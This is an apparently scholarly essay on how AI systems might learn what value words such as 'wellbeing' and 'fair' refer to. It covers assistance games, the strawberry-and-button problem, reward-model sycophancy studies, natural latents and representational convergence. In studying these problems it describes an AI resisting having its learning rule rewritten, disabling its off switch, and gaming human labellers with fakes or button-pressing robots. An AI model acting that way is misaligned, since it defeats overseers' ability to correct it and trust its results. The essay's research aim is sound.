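In the paperclip example, people want none of the three things the AI considers. Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had initially given the truth a probability of zero, which nobody should do. He added that an AI whose final estimate was slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts. He also thought it real progress to replace a list of human values with a rule for learning them, just as one can write a provably correct procedure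 for finding square roots without knowing the square root of a particular trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that the right rule is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves, but he thought that every rule anyone could currently state would lead the AI far from human values by the time the evidence ran out, and that the AI would then not let anyone rewrite the rule. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct.

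Yudkowsky complained that nobody knew how to make modern AI systems play assistance games. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a method called AssistanceZero now does so at scale, in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, the designers of a game can make sure that the true goal is among the possibilities. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that Russell's result about the off switch assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and building one is itself a hard problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the original off-switch paper already raised the worry that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and only then decide. The 2026 paper also describes Elliott Thornley's alternative, which is to give an AI no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time,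 so that it could accept being switched off without being uncertain about its goal.

The objection does not settle whether an AI could find out what "wellbeing" refers to. If the AI's rule for learning from people matches what fixes the word's referent, then an AI that resists a principal who wants only comfort is pursuing what the principal asked for. If the rule is wrong, the AI will resist just as confidently while pursuing something nobody asked for. So designers cannot rely on the AI's uncertainty to make up for a mistaken theory of reference. They need a correct theory or some other way to stop the AI.

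### The strawberry and the button

A learning rule can go wrong even for a simple word like "strawberry". An AI that learns from a camera stores only images of strawberries. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, distinguishes the goal of having a strawberry present from the goal of seeing certain pixels, which the AI could achieve by holding a picture in front of the camera. Designers want the goal to be about what causes the image, but the image has many causes, and so do the labels that people attach to it.

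Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates the problem with designers who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it the concept, User1 places various objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Each press comes at the end of a causal chain in which a farm grows a strawberry, User1 puts it on the pedestal, User2 sees it and believes it is a strawberry, and her finger pushes the button. The designers mean the strawberry, but "things that User2 believes are strawberries" and "things that lead to a button press" also fit the examples. An AI that had learned one of these concepts instead might make a convincing plastic strawberry or build a small robot to press the button.

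These concepts fit the examples better. Suppose that User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A full account of what makes the button go down explains that label, but nothing about strawberries does. Causes near the button carry the influence of everything earlier in the chain, including any errors introduced along the way. So an AI trying to predict the labels will do best by predicting User2, if it understands enough about User2.

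One might hope that a preference for simple concepts would prevent this, since a strawberry is much simpler than a person. An invented calculation shows when it would. Suppose that a learner chooses the concept that lets it write down both the concept and the labels in the fewest bits. If it uses "strawberry", it also has to record which labels are errors. When a fraction *p* of the labels are errors, the best code for recording them needs on average

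*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per label. With 2% errors this is about 0.141 bits, so for 1,000 labels the record costs about 141 bits. A model of User2 that predicted every error would need no such record. It would therefore win if it was less than 141 bits more complex than the concept of a strawberry.

| Labels | Errors | Cost of recording all the errors | Cost if a model of User2 predicts half of them |
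|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 141 bits | 81 bits |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,410 bits | 810 bits |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 14,100 bits | 8,100 bits |

Suppose a model of User2 takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the concept of a strawberry. With 1,000 labels, the strawberry concept is well ahead. If the model predicts every error, it moves ahead at about 35,000 labels and leads by about 9,100 bits at 100,000 labels. If it predicts only half of the errors, it still leads by about 1,000 bits at 100,000 labels. A fixed preference for simple concepts is therefore outweighed as the data grow, as long as the errors are predictable. If the errors are purely random, no model can predict them, and the strawberry concept stays ahead however many labels there are.

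The 5,000-bit figure may also overstate the strawberry's advantage. An AI that works with people needs a detailed model of them for other reasons. Once it has one, defining its concept as "what User2 would label" adds only the length of a short pointer to that model.

Reference magnetism suggests a different way to balance fit against naturalness. In the earlier example of the word "wrong", fit was the number of correct uses out of 100, so collecting more uses would not have made naturalness count for less. A learner could copy this by increasing its penalty for complexity in proportion to the number of labels, but then it could never learn anything subtle, however much evidence it had. Suppose people label thousands of lives as high or low in wellbeing. Nearly all the labels follow comfort, but 2% rate a comfortable life as low because the person is lonely. In the data, those labels look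 just like a 2% error rate. A learner with a strict penalty treats them as noise and misses the importance of friendship, while a learner with a mild penalty learns that friendship matters but also learns all the labellers' predictable mistakes.

### Ways to keep to the strawberry

One of several remedies Arbital discusses is for the AI to be conservative and stay as close as possible to the examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. This is sensible for strawberries, but for wellbeing it would restrict the AI to the kinds of life its principal already approves of, so the AI would never correct the principal's theory of wellbeing.

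An AI could also notice the ambiguity and ask which concept the designers meant. It would have to ask in words, because an experiment would give the wrong answer. If the AI tested whether the goal is a strawberry or a button press by pressing the button with nothing on the pedestal, the label would be positive. Adding a third person to overrule User2's mistakes only lengthens the chain, since a capable AI could model and fool that person too.

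A more technical remedy is to forbid the AI's concept of a strawberry from depending on User2 or on the button. Arbital warns that the concept might still come to depend on them indirectly, through some extremely complicated property of the object on the pedestal that encodes how User2 would react to it. Designers could cap the concept's complexity once the AI had learned it well, or watch for signs that it was starting to include facts about people. Arbital suggests that this may be workable, and proposes testing it on toy problems in which the simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the AI can press the button itself.

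Value words raise a further difficulty. A designer can safely stop an AI from reasoning about User2's psychology when the label is "strawberry", because her psychology is no part of what a strawberry is. But if idealised descriptivism is true, "wellbeing" refers to whatever fits the description that people like User2 would reach on reflection, and an AI that isn't allowed to reason about her mind cannot find it. Designers would have to keep the AI from following her mistakes while still letting it reason about her better judgement.

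Another approach is to use very few labels. The AI first builds a model of the world from unlabelled observations, and people then give it a handful of examples to show which of its concepts they mean. Recording one error among 50 labels takes about 7 bits, so modelling the labellers to predict that error saves bits only if the model is very small. But a handful of examples fits many concepts. If all the dogs in the pictures are standing on grass, the grass may become part of the concept. The AI's concepts may also divide the world so differently from ours that none of them matches what we meant.

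### What reward models have learned

Developers of language models use something like User2's button on a huge scale. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The scores could follow either the quality the developers intended or the way raters react.

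A mild bias in the raters can have a large effect on a language model's behaviour. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are *e* raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose that a user states a false belief and that, 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user. The reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training on such a gap changes the language model's behaviour. In this simple case, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e*^(0.41*β*), where *β* measures how hard the training pushes for reward. If the model agreed half the time before training and *β* is 5, it will agree about 88% of the time after.

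They then checked how often real reward models have a gap of this kind. For many factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. When they generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Shapira and colleagues treat this tendency to reward agreement as a feature of the raters' preferences, which the reward model has learned correctly.

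Reward models do not always follow the raters either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They asked people which version was better and compared the majority's choices with those of several reward models and of language models acting as judges. The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) but a clear positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have turned this slight tendency into a rule of thumb.

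These reward models have learned crude shortcuts that fit people's choices rather badly, whereas the AI in the strawberry case fits the labels better than "strawberry" does because it understands User2. Better reward models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, but that will bring them closer to what raters choose, which may not be what the developers want.

Experts' preferences can differ from their own judgments of accuracy and safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The model whose answers clinicians most often preferred, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in preference, failed in 6.8%. These figures do not show which model is safer, because the models did not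 all face the same cases. But within the comparisons, surface features such as length and clarity explained the clinicians' choices slightly better than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. The ratings are also labels and may contain errors, but the same experts gave different verdicts when asked which answer was better than when asked whether an answer was safe, so it matters a good deal which question developers ask.

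Using more raters helps only with errors that differ from one rater to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who label under the same working conditions may share a bias, and that measuring agreement between raters would miss it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues similarly that disagreement among several combined automated judges reveals the errors specific to each, but not an error they all share. If a whole society undervalues friendship, its raters will agree with one another, so comparing their labels won't reveal the mistake.

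### Telling the learner about its raters

Some remedies correct a specific bias, which researchers have to identify first. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the padded or flattering answer was marked as the worse one. This lowered the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty for agreeing with a false belief that would stop training from making agreement more common. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

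In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try a method closer to what the strawberry case requires. They note that a preference for simplicity already corrects some errors. In experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes. Systematic errors, such as a taste for flattery, tend to survive because they are simple too. Harris and colleagues therefore describe the rater to the model during training, so that it can attribute the errors to the rater instead of learning them as part of the task. When they use the model, they describe a better rater than any described in training.

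In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It received some reward for agreeing even when the answer was wrong, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training the model with moderately to highly suggestible evaluators, the researchers told it that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. It then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. But the result varied widely between runs, and in three of the nine the model stayed about as agreeable as before. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The original model, before this training,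 scored 82.0%.

The method undid part of the damage from bad labels when the model could already do arithmetic and roughly understood what "unbiased" means. To use it for wellbeing, designers would have to describe a rater who never mistakes comfort for wellbeing. That description would help only if the model's word "wellbeing" already referred to the right thing.

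## Would a mind with different concepts find the same structure?

Describing a better rater to an AI helps only if the AI has a variable for what that rater is good at judging. An AI that learned about the world in its own way might not have one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the general difficulty the pointers problem.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer. Light and sound reach our eyes and ears, and we explain them by supposing that there are trees, friends and happy people. A latent variable is one that someone infers rather than observes. On Wentworth's account, a person's values are a function whose inputs are latent variables in that person's own model of the world.

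Yet people want others to actually be happy, not just to seem happy. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a remote country, but the person notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI concludes that they want genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned what affects the person's estimate of how good a world is. To explain what it should have learned instead, we have to say what the person's variables correspond to in the world.

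The variables people care about sometimes correspond to nothing in the world. Someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, but there are no ghosts. An AI that adopted this person's model would make bad predictions, but a more accurate model might not contain the variable the person cares about. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions does not avoid the problem, because the actions may not fit into their model either. A premodern thinker could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

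What the AI should do about ghosts depends partly on the person's other values. Someone who leaves out food for their grandparents' ghosts might stop when they no longer believe in ghosts, or might carry on as a way of remembering their grandparents. No general method of matching variables between models could let an AI predict which they would do.

Trees are a more hopeful case. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree tells you about others, because knowing this improves anyone's predictions. In later work, he tries to specify exactly when a variable in one mind must have a counterpart in another.

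### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may explain what they see with different latent variables, but each agent's variables must fully account for the connection between the two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

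A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container roughly meets both conditions. Once we know the temperature, we can't learn anything about the motion of the molecules in one corner from their motion in another, and a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container. The genes that a mother and daughter share may explain why their heights are related, but they fail the second condition because we can't work them out from either height.

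Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. Suppose first that it is a natural latent, and that Bob, knowing his own variable, is still unsure of the value of Alice's. Learning *X*₁ would tell him that value. Since *X*₂ also reveals it, he would have learned something new about *X*₂ from *X*₁. But his own variable already accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so he cannot have been unsure.

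The other direction follows because Bob could use all of *X*₁ as his latent variable. This satisfies the mediation condition, since once his variable is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so she must be able to compute her variable from *X*₁ alone. By the same argument, she must be able to compute it from *X*₂ alone. If both agents use natural latents for the same two parts, each can compute the other's, and the two variables differ only in how the agents label them.

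### A biased coin

Suppose Alice and Bob both study 1,000 flips of a biased coin. Alice thinks in terms of the coin's bias, while Bob uses a large neural network that predicts the flips equally well. This setup follows a die example in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. The first 500 flips are *X*₁ and the other 500 are *X*₂. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the first condition holds exactly. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the standard error of an estimate from either half is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about two percentage points. Both halves therefore give nearly the same estimate, and the second condition holds approximately. The variables in Bob's network that connect the two halves must then roughly encode the bias, even if the network's designers never thought about biased coins.

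Dividing the flips into halves matters because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. If each flip counted as a separate part, the second condition would fail.

The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. Let *ε*₁ be the information that the two parts still share once we know Bob's variable, and let *ε*₂ be the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that can remain after we see just one part. Then:

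uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's ≤ *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for someone who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then repeats this with the same coin. All biases are equally likely beforehand. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the two batches will have the same majority, so seeing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit without seeing it. Here *ε*₁ is zero, because the bias explains everything the batches have in common. Someone who knew the bias would therefore have at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well within this limit.

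Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why very different minds might end up using natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts, which suits a mind with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which suits a mind that has to work with incomplete information. They present this as plausible but do not prove it.

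### Whether "wellbeing" and "fair" would qualify

Not every pair of parts has a natural latent, and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that everyday concepts such as cars and trees seem to need more complicated structures made from several latents. "Wellbeing" could therefore meet the two conditions only roughly.

Suppose that a person's wellbeing is either high or low, with equal probability. We have two signs of it, such as how well they sleep and how often they laugh. Each sign is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. One sign leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the theorem limits the uncertainty about Alice's variable to 0.94 bits. This limit is almost useless, since the uncertainty was only 1 bit to begin with. If we instead divide ten such signs into two groups of five, each group leaves only about 0.04 bits, and the limit falls to about 0.09. Many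 unreliable signs can together show a person's wellbeing with little uncertainty, just as many flips can show the bias of a coin.

This works only if the signs go wrong independently. A comfortable recluse has a secure income, a good diet and a quiet house. All three reflect comfort, so together they are little better evidence of high wellbeing than any one of them alone. If comfort affects the signs in both groups, the first condition fails too, because the groups will share something that wellbeing does not explain.

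If human goods sustain one another, as Boyd claims, someone who knew about a large enough part of a person's life could estimate how the rest was going, so even a mind with strange concepts would have reason to keep track of the whole cluster. But people disagree about wellbeing mainly when a life has some of these goods and lacks others. In those cases, different parts of the life support different answers about how well it is going, and no variable meets both conditions.

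The word "fair" raises another difficulty. Suppose two groups of workers complain about a pay scale because it breaks a norm about pay that everyone accepts. An observer could infer from either group's complaints that the scale breaks the norm. An AI with alien concepts would probably find this variable, which is whether the scale breaks the norm these workers accept. But a worker who says the norm itself is unfair, because it gives women less for the same job, is presumably not talking about that variable.

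Even people may not share a single variable for "fair". *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) reviews reasons to expect people's ideas of natural kinds to be more alike than their ideas of social and abstract things. We can check our ideas of apples against apples, but we pick up much of our idea of fairness from convention and from how others talk. The paper cites some early support for this, including brain-imaging research in which social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people.

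### Translation and reference

Natural latents resemble the natural properties of reference magnetism, the view that a word refers to the candidate that best balances naturalness with fit. In both cases, some candidates are better than others regardless of what anyone calls them. Natural latents avoid magnetism's problem with the choice of basic terms, because their two conditions concern only probabilities, which stay the same however we name or encode the variables.

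Natural latents depend on which parts of the world we compare. If we compare different months of someone's life, the natural latent might be something like temperament. If we compare their work with their home life, it might be physical health. Either could be easy for any mind to find without being what the principal means by "wellbeing".

The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can translate Bob's variable into hers, but it doesn't settle what her words refer to. If her word "wellbeing" stands for a natural latent, then Bob's model already contains what he needs to understand her. But the proof doesn't show that it does stand for one. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents still have to work out which words go with which latents, over which parts of the world. To conclude that "wellbeing" refers to a natural latent, we would need a theory of reference as well. A magnetist could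 use natural latents as the measure of naturalness, but would still have to say how to weigh naturalness against fit with usage. On Boyd's view, the latent would also have to regulate how people use the word.

The second condition excludes some things that people value. If someone hides their misery so well that nothing they say or do reveals it, no other part of the world carries that information, so their misery is not a natural latent. Most of us would still say that it lowers their wellbeing. Wentworth himself listed the difference between a real smile and a fixed grin among the things people care about.

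A more basic objection is that the theorem assumes a variable that meets the conditions and does not explain why any should exist. Physics explains this for the gas. Collisions between molecules soon destroy nearly all information about the gas's initial state, but its total energy stays the same. Even a superintelligence would have to use something equivalent to temperature, unless it could track every molecule. Nobody has a comparable explanation for windows, let alone for wellbeing. Relaxing the conditions enough to include windows may also let in a vast number of other variables, and which of them a mind uses could depend on how it is built, what it has learned from and what it is trying to do.

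### Do neural networks converge?

Researchers can also look for convergence directly by comparing what different neural networks have learned. In 2024, Huh and colleagues gave pairs of networks matching inputs, such as images for one and their captions for the other, and checked whether both networks represented the same items as similar. Larger and more capable networks matched more closely, even when one had learned from images and the other from text. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

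Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two features of the measurements exaggerate the trend. Several common measures give unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions a network uses to represent each item. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that images no longer went with their own captions, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

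After the correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Different networks still represented the same items as close neighbours, but the distances between items differed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this, reporting that large-scale relations among items also converge, though less so as the test requires distances to match more exactly. Either result leaves some real convergence, but much less than a single shared representation of reality.

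Other results suggest that the similarity comes from how people build and train the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a similarity of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared architecture and data. However, it uses one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the high score for untrained models may be partly an artefact.

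*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models. Three reliably grouped words from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. We would expect this if the models had mostly learned which words occur together, though the paper leaves the question open.

### Value concepts inside language models

Most of this research concerns everyday objects or general text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the most detailed test of moral concepts. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, a simple classifier finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates sentences about that concern from matched neutral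 sentences. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The average similarity between the six moral directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the model distinguishes fairness from loyalty but also represents what they have in common. Three models with different designs and sizes showed much the same pattern. The psychologists' theory separates concerns that protect individuals, such as care, from those that bind groups together, such as sanctity, but in these models care was closest to sanctity. The test of this grouping was too weak to be conclusive, because six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways.

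All three models came from one laboratory and learned from similar text, and another AI model generated most of the test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the structure reflects the statistics of the training text. The study is therefore good evidence that changing a model's design does not disturb these concepts, but it provides little evidence about a mind that learned from different material.

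Other studies compare language models with people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models separate moral concerns as people do when labelling text, even before any training in how to behave. Several studies use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which places similar values side by side on a circle and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that values inside a language model form clusters consistent with the circle. But *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that a model represented some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, in similar ways.

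The results are less consistent when models have to make judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) posed moral dilemmas in several languages, examined which moral values predicted the models' answers, and found little evidence of a value structure common to all the languages. A model can evidently relate value words to each other roughly as people do without applying that structure consistently in its judgements.

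### Shared data or a shared world

Any convergence among the networks could arise because they found structure that any capable mind would find, or because they learned from the same human sources. Nearly all of them have learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, with cameras designed for human eyes, of things they found interesting. If two such networks both have a concept of a car, the reason may be that both learned how people talk about and photograph cars.

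Adding more kinds of data, such as medical scans and satellite images, would weaken this explanation only a little, because people chose what to measure there too. A better test would train a network without any human language, on observations of people dividing food, arguing and reconciling. If the network developed a variable that tracked fairness, that would be evidence of structure in the world. None of the studies of moral concepts does this.

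If AI concepts overlap with human ones because of human data, the overlap could fade as AI systems learn more from simulations or their own experiments, but it should last if it comes from the world. These two explanations are harder to separate for value words than for a word like "car", because what people say about fairness is part of how they treat one another fairly or unfairly.

Whichever explanation is right, agreement between networks does not show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a badly lit horse triggers the same internal state as a dog, we need a reason to say that the state represents dogs and was triggered by mistake, rather than that it represents dogs and badly lit horses. Perfect agreement between two networks would not give us that reason. Likewise,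 even if every language model had the same variable for "fair", it might track fairness or only what people call fair. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the system uses a state for, much as teleosemantics does for bees and toads.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth put a probability of about 10–20% on AI systems having fundamentally alien concepts where it matters. He considers an extreme case in which human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into the AI's model. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would then care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that met that definition using fewer resources.

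Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected much less overlap for what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that has them. His example was the concept "easy to understand". Easiness is not a feature of the environment, and an AI that never experienced anything like effort might sort problems in some other way, perhaps by which method solves them. He thinks that human values are heavily reflective. Another commenter gave examples of reflective values, such as our concern with our own emotions and our wish to have some control over our future.

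This would make naturalness relative to a kind of mind, and variables that are obvious to a human might be contrived for an AI. But as one reply pointed out, people are part of the AI's environment. To predict what people will do, an AI needs variables for what they value and what they will come to value. Someone who watches a young cousin grow up can often foresee what the cousin will care about as an adult. The reply adds that even people's failed attempts to explain their values are easier to predict if one knows what they were trying to say, just as students' mistakes are easier to predict if one knows the right answer.

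That seems a good answer to the worry that an AI could not represent human values at all. It does not show that the AI would use those variables in its own goals, and the person who gave it did not expect the AI to do so by default. It also changes what the AI has to find, because an AI without effort or loneliness of its own would arrive at "easy" and "wellbeing" through a model of human minds. It would need to understand how people think of these things before it could look for anything beyond what people think.

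### Modelling the person's own concepts

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that an AI cannot learn what people value without modelling the concepts they use. For example, a person may stand in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes the person knows what it is might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

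The usual way to infer what someone wants from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. The AI looks for the goals *R* that would best explain an observed path *ζ*, and assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues have the AI infer the person's simplified picture *T̃* at the same time:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ *P*(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

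They also give a limit on how much worse an AI could do by ignoring the person's picture of the world. The limit is proportional to the largest mismatch between that picture and the real world, multiplied by *γ*/(1 − *γ*)², where *γ* is the weight given to future rewards. The multiplier is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so even a small mismatch could lead to a large loss when someone is planning far ahead.

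In the main example, a woman wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may wrongly infer that she prefers it.

The researchers turned this into a set of grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that act as walls, except for some pale squares that one can walk through. They simulated four walkers, who preferred either pink or yellow and either knew or did not know about the pale squares. Each walker crossed three grids. The one who preferred pink but did not know about the pale squares could reach pink in only one grid, and went to yellow in the other two. An AI that inferred only goals was confident that this walker preferred yellow. An AI that also inferred what the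 walker believed about the grid got the right answer.

One hundred people then watched the same paths. They identified the preferred goal correctly 98% or 99% of the time for three of the walkers, and 70% for the difficult one. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the AI that modelled both, and at 0.76 with those of the other AI, though these figures come from only four walkers. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the pale squares, and the researchers had built the same possibility into the successful AI. They acknowledge that in real life a person might have overlooked countless things.

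The argument requires the AI to learn the human's way of dividing up the world, but this need not count against externalism. The AI in the example learns the woman's picture of the streets so that it can identify what she wants even though her picture is incomplete. Once it knows that she is unaware of the unlocked building, it can work out that she wants the bakery and show her the way in.

The case of "wellbeing" is harder than the bakery example because the woman and the AI agree about what a bakery is, but the AI may not know what a principal means by "wellbeing". A principal who chooses comfort over friendship may have overlooked something about what friendship does for people, as the woman overlooked the door, or may simply mean comfort by "wellbeing". Both explanations fit the same choices, so the method of Rane and colleagues can tell them apart only if the AI starts with a good idea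 of which mistakes people make about wellbeing.

Asking the principal for a definition might help, but perhaps not much. Durstewitz and Buehler collected short personal definitions of concepts from 125 people and used them to predict what each person would count as an example. The predictions were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and people's own consistency limited the achievable accuracy to about 89%.

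## Do language models refer to what people refer to with value words?

People learn the word "fair" from examples of its use, hardly ever from a definition, and few could define it. Language models also learn it from examples, but mostly from text, and they have never shared a cake or waited in a queue. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a system to a very clever octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might come to use "coconut" exactly as people do, but Bender and Koller think it would not know what the word means, because it has never been ashore. If "fair" is like "coconut" in this respect, a model that writes "this pay scale is fair" may not be making any claim about fairness.

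### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use externalism to answer this kind of doubt. They imagine that ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article, which falsely stated that Peano proved this in 1931. He knows nothing else of substance about Peano, and what he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. Luke is still saying something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, while the ants' trail refers to nobody.

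Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano through a chain of speakers. Suppose a language model learns from the same sentence and then produces it. The model has received only a string of symbols, but that string has a history that leads to Peano. The model has no access to this history, but Luke doesn't either, and he would get it wrong if asked.

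Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they consider two possible conditions for belonging. One is the ability to draw ordinary inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", which a system that learns how words relate to one another should be good at. The other is an intention to use a word for whatever the community uses it for. This intention can't require explicit thoughts about speech communities, since small children refer to things without such thoughts. They leave open whether a model could have the intention implicitly, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

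Their last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that reference does not require seeing or touching things. But Izzy has a human mind and can presumably form intentions, so his case does not show that a system without intentions could refer.

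### Inheriting a word without an intention

Kripke required a new speaker to intend to keep a name's referent. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that anything else that keeps the referent the same will do. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so no such intention. On Koch's account, training keeps the referent the same by adjusting the model until it uses words as its training texts do. After that, a speaker only has to avoid forming an intention to use the word differently, and a model meets this condition because it forms no intentions.

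Koch extends the argument from names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms. Such a term applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to actual samples, as "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in this glass. Koch counts words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard" (a basketball position), as paradigm terms. He draws on Sally Haslanger's view that the samples need only belong to some objective type, which doesn't have to be a natural kind.

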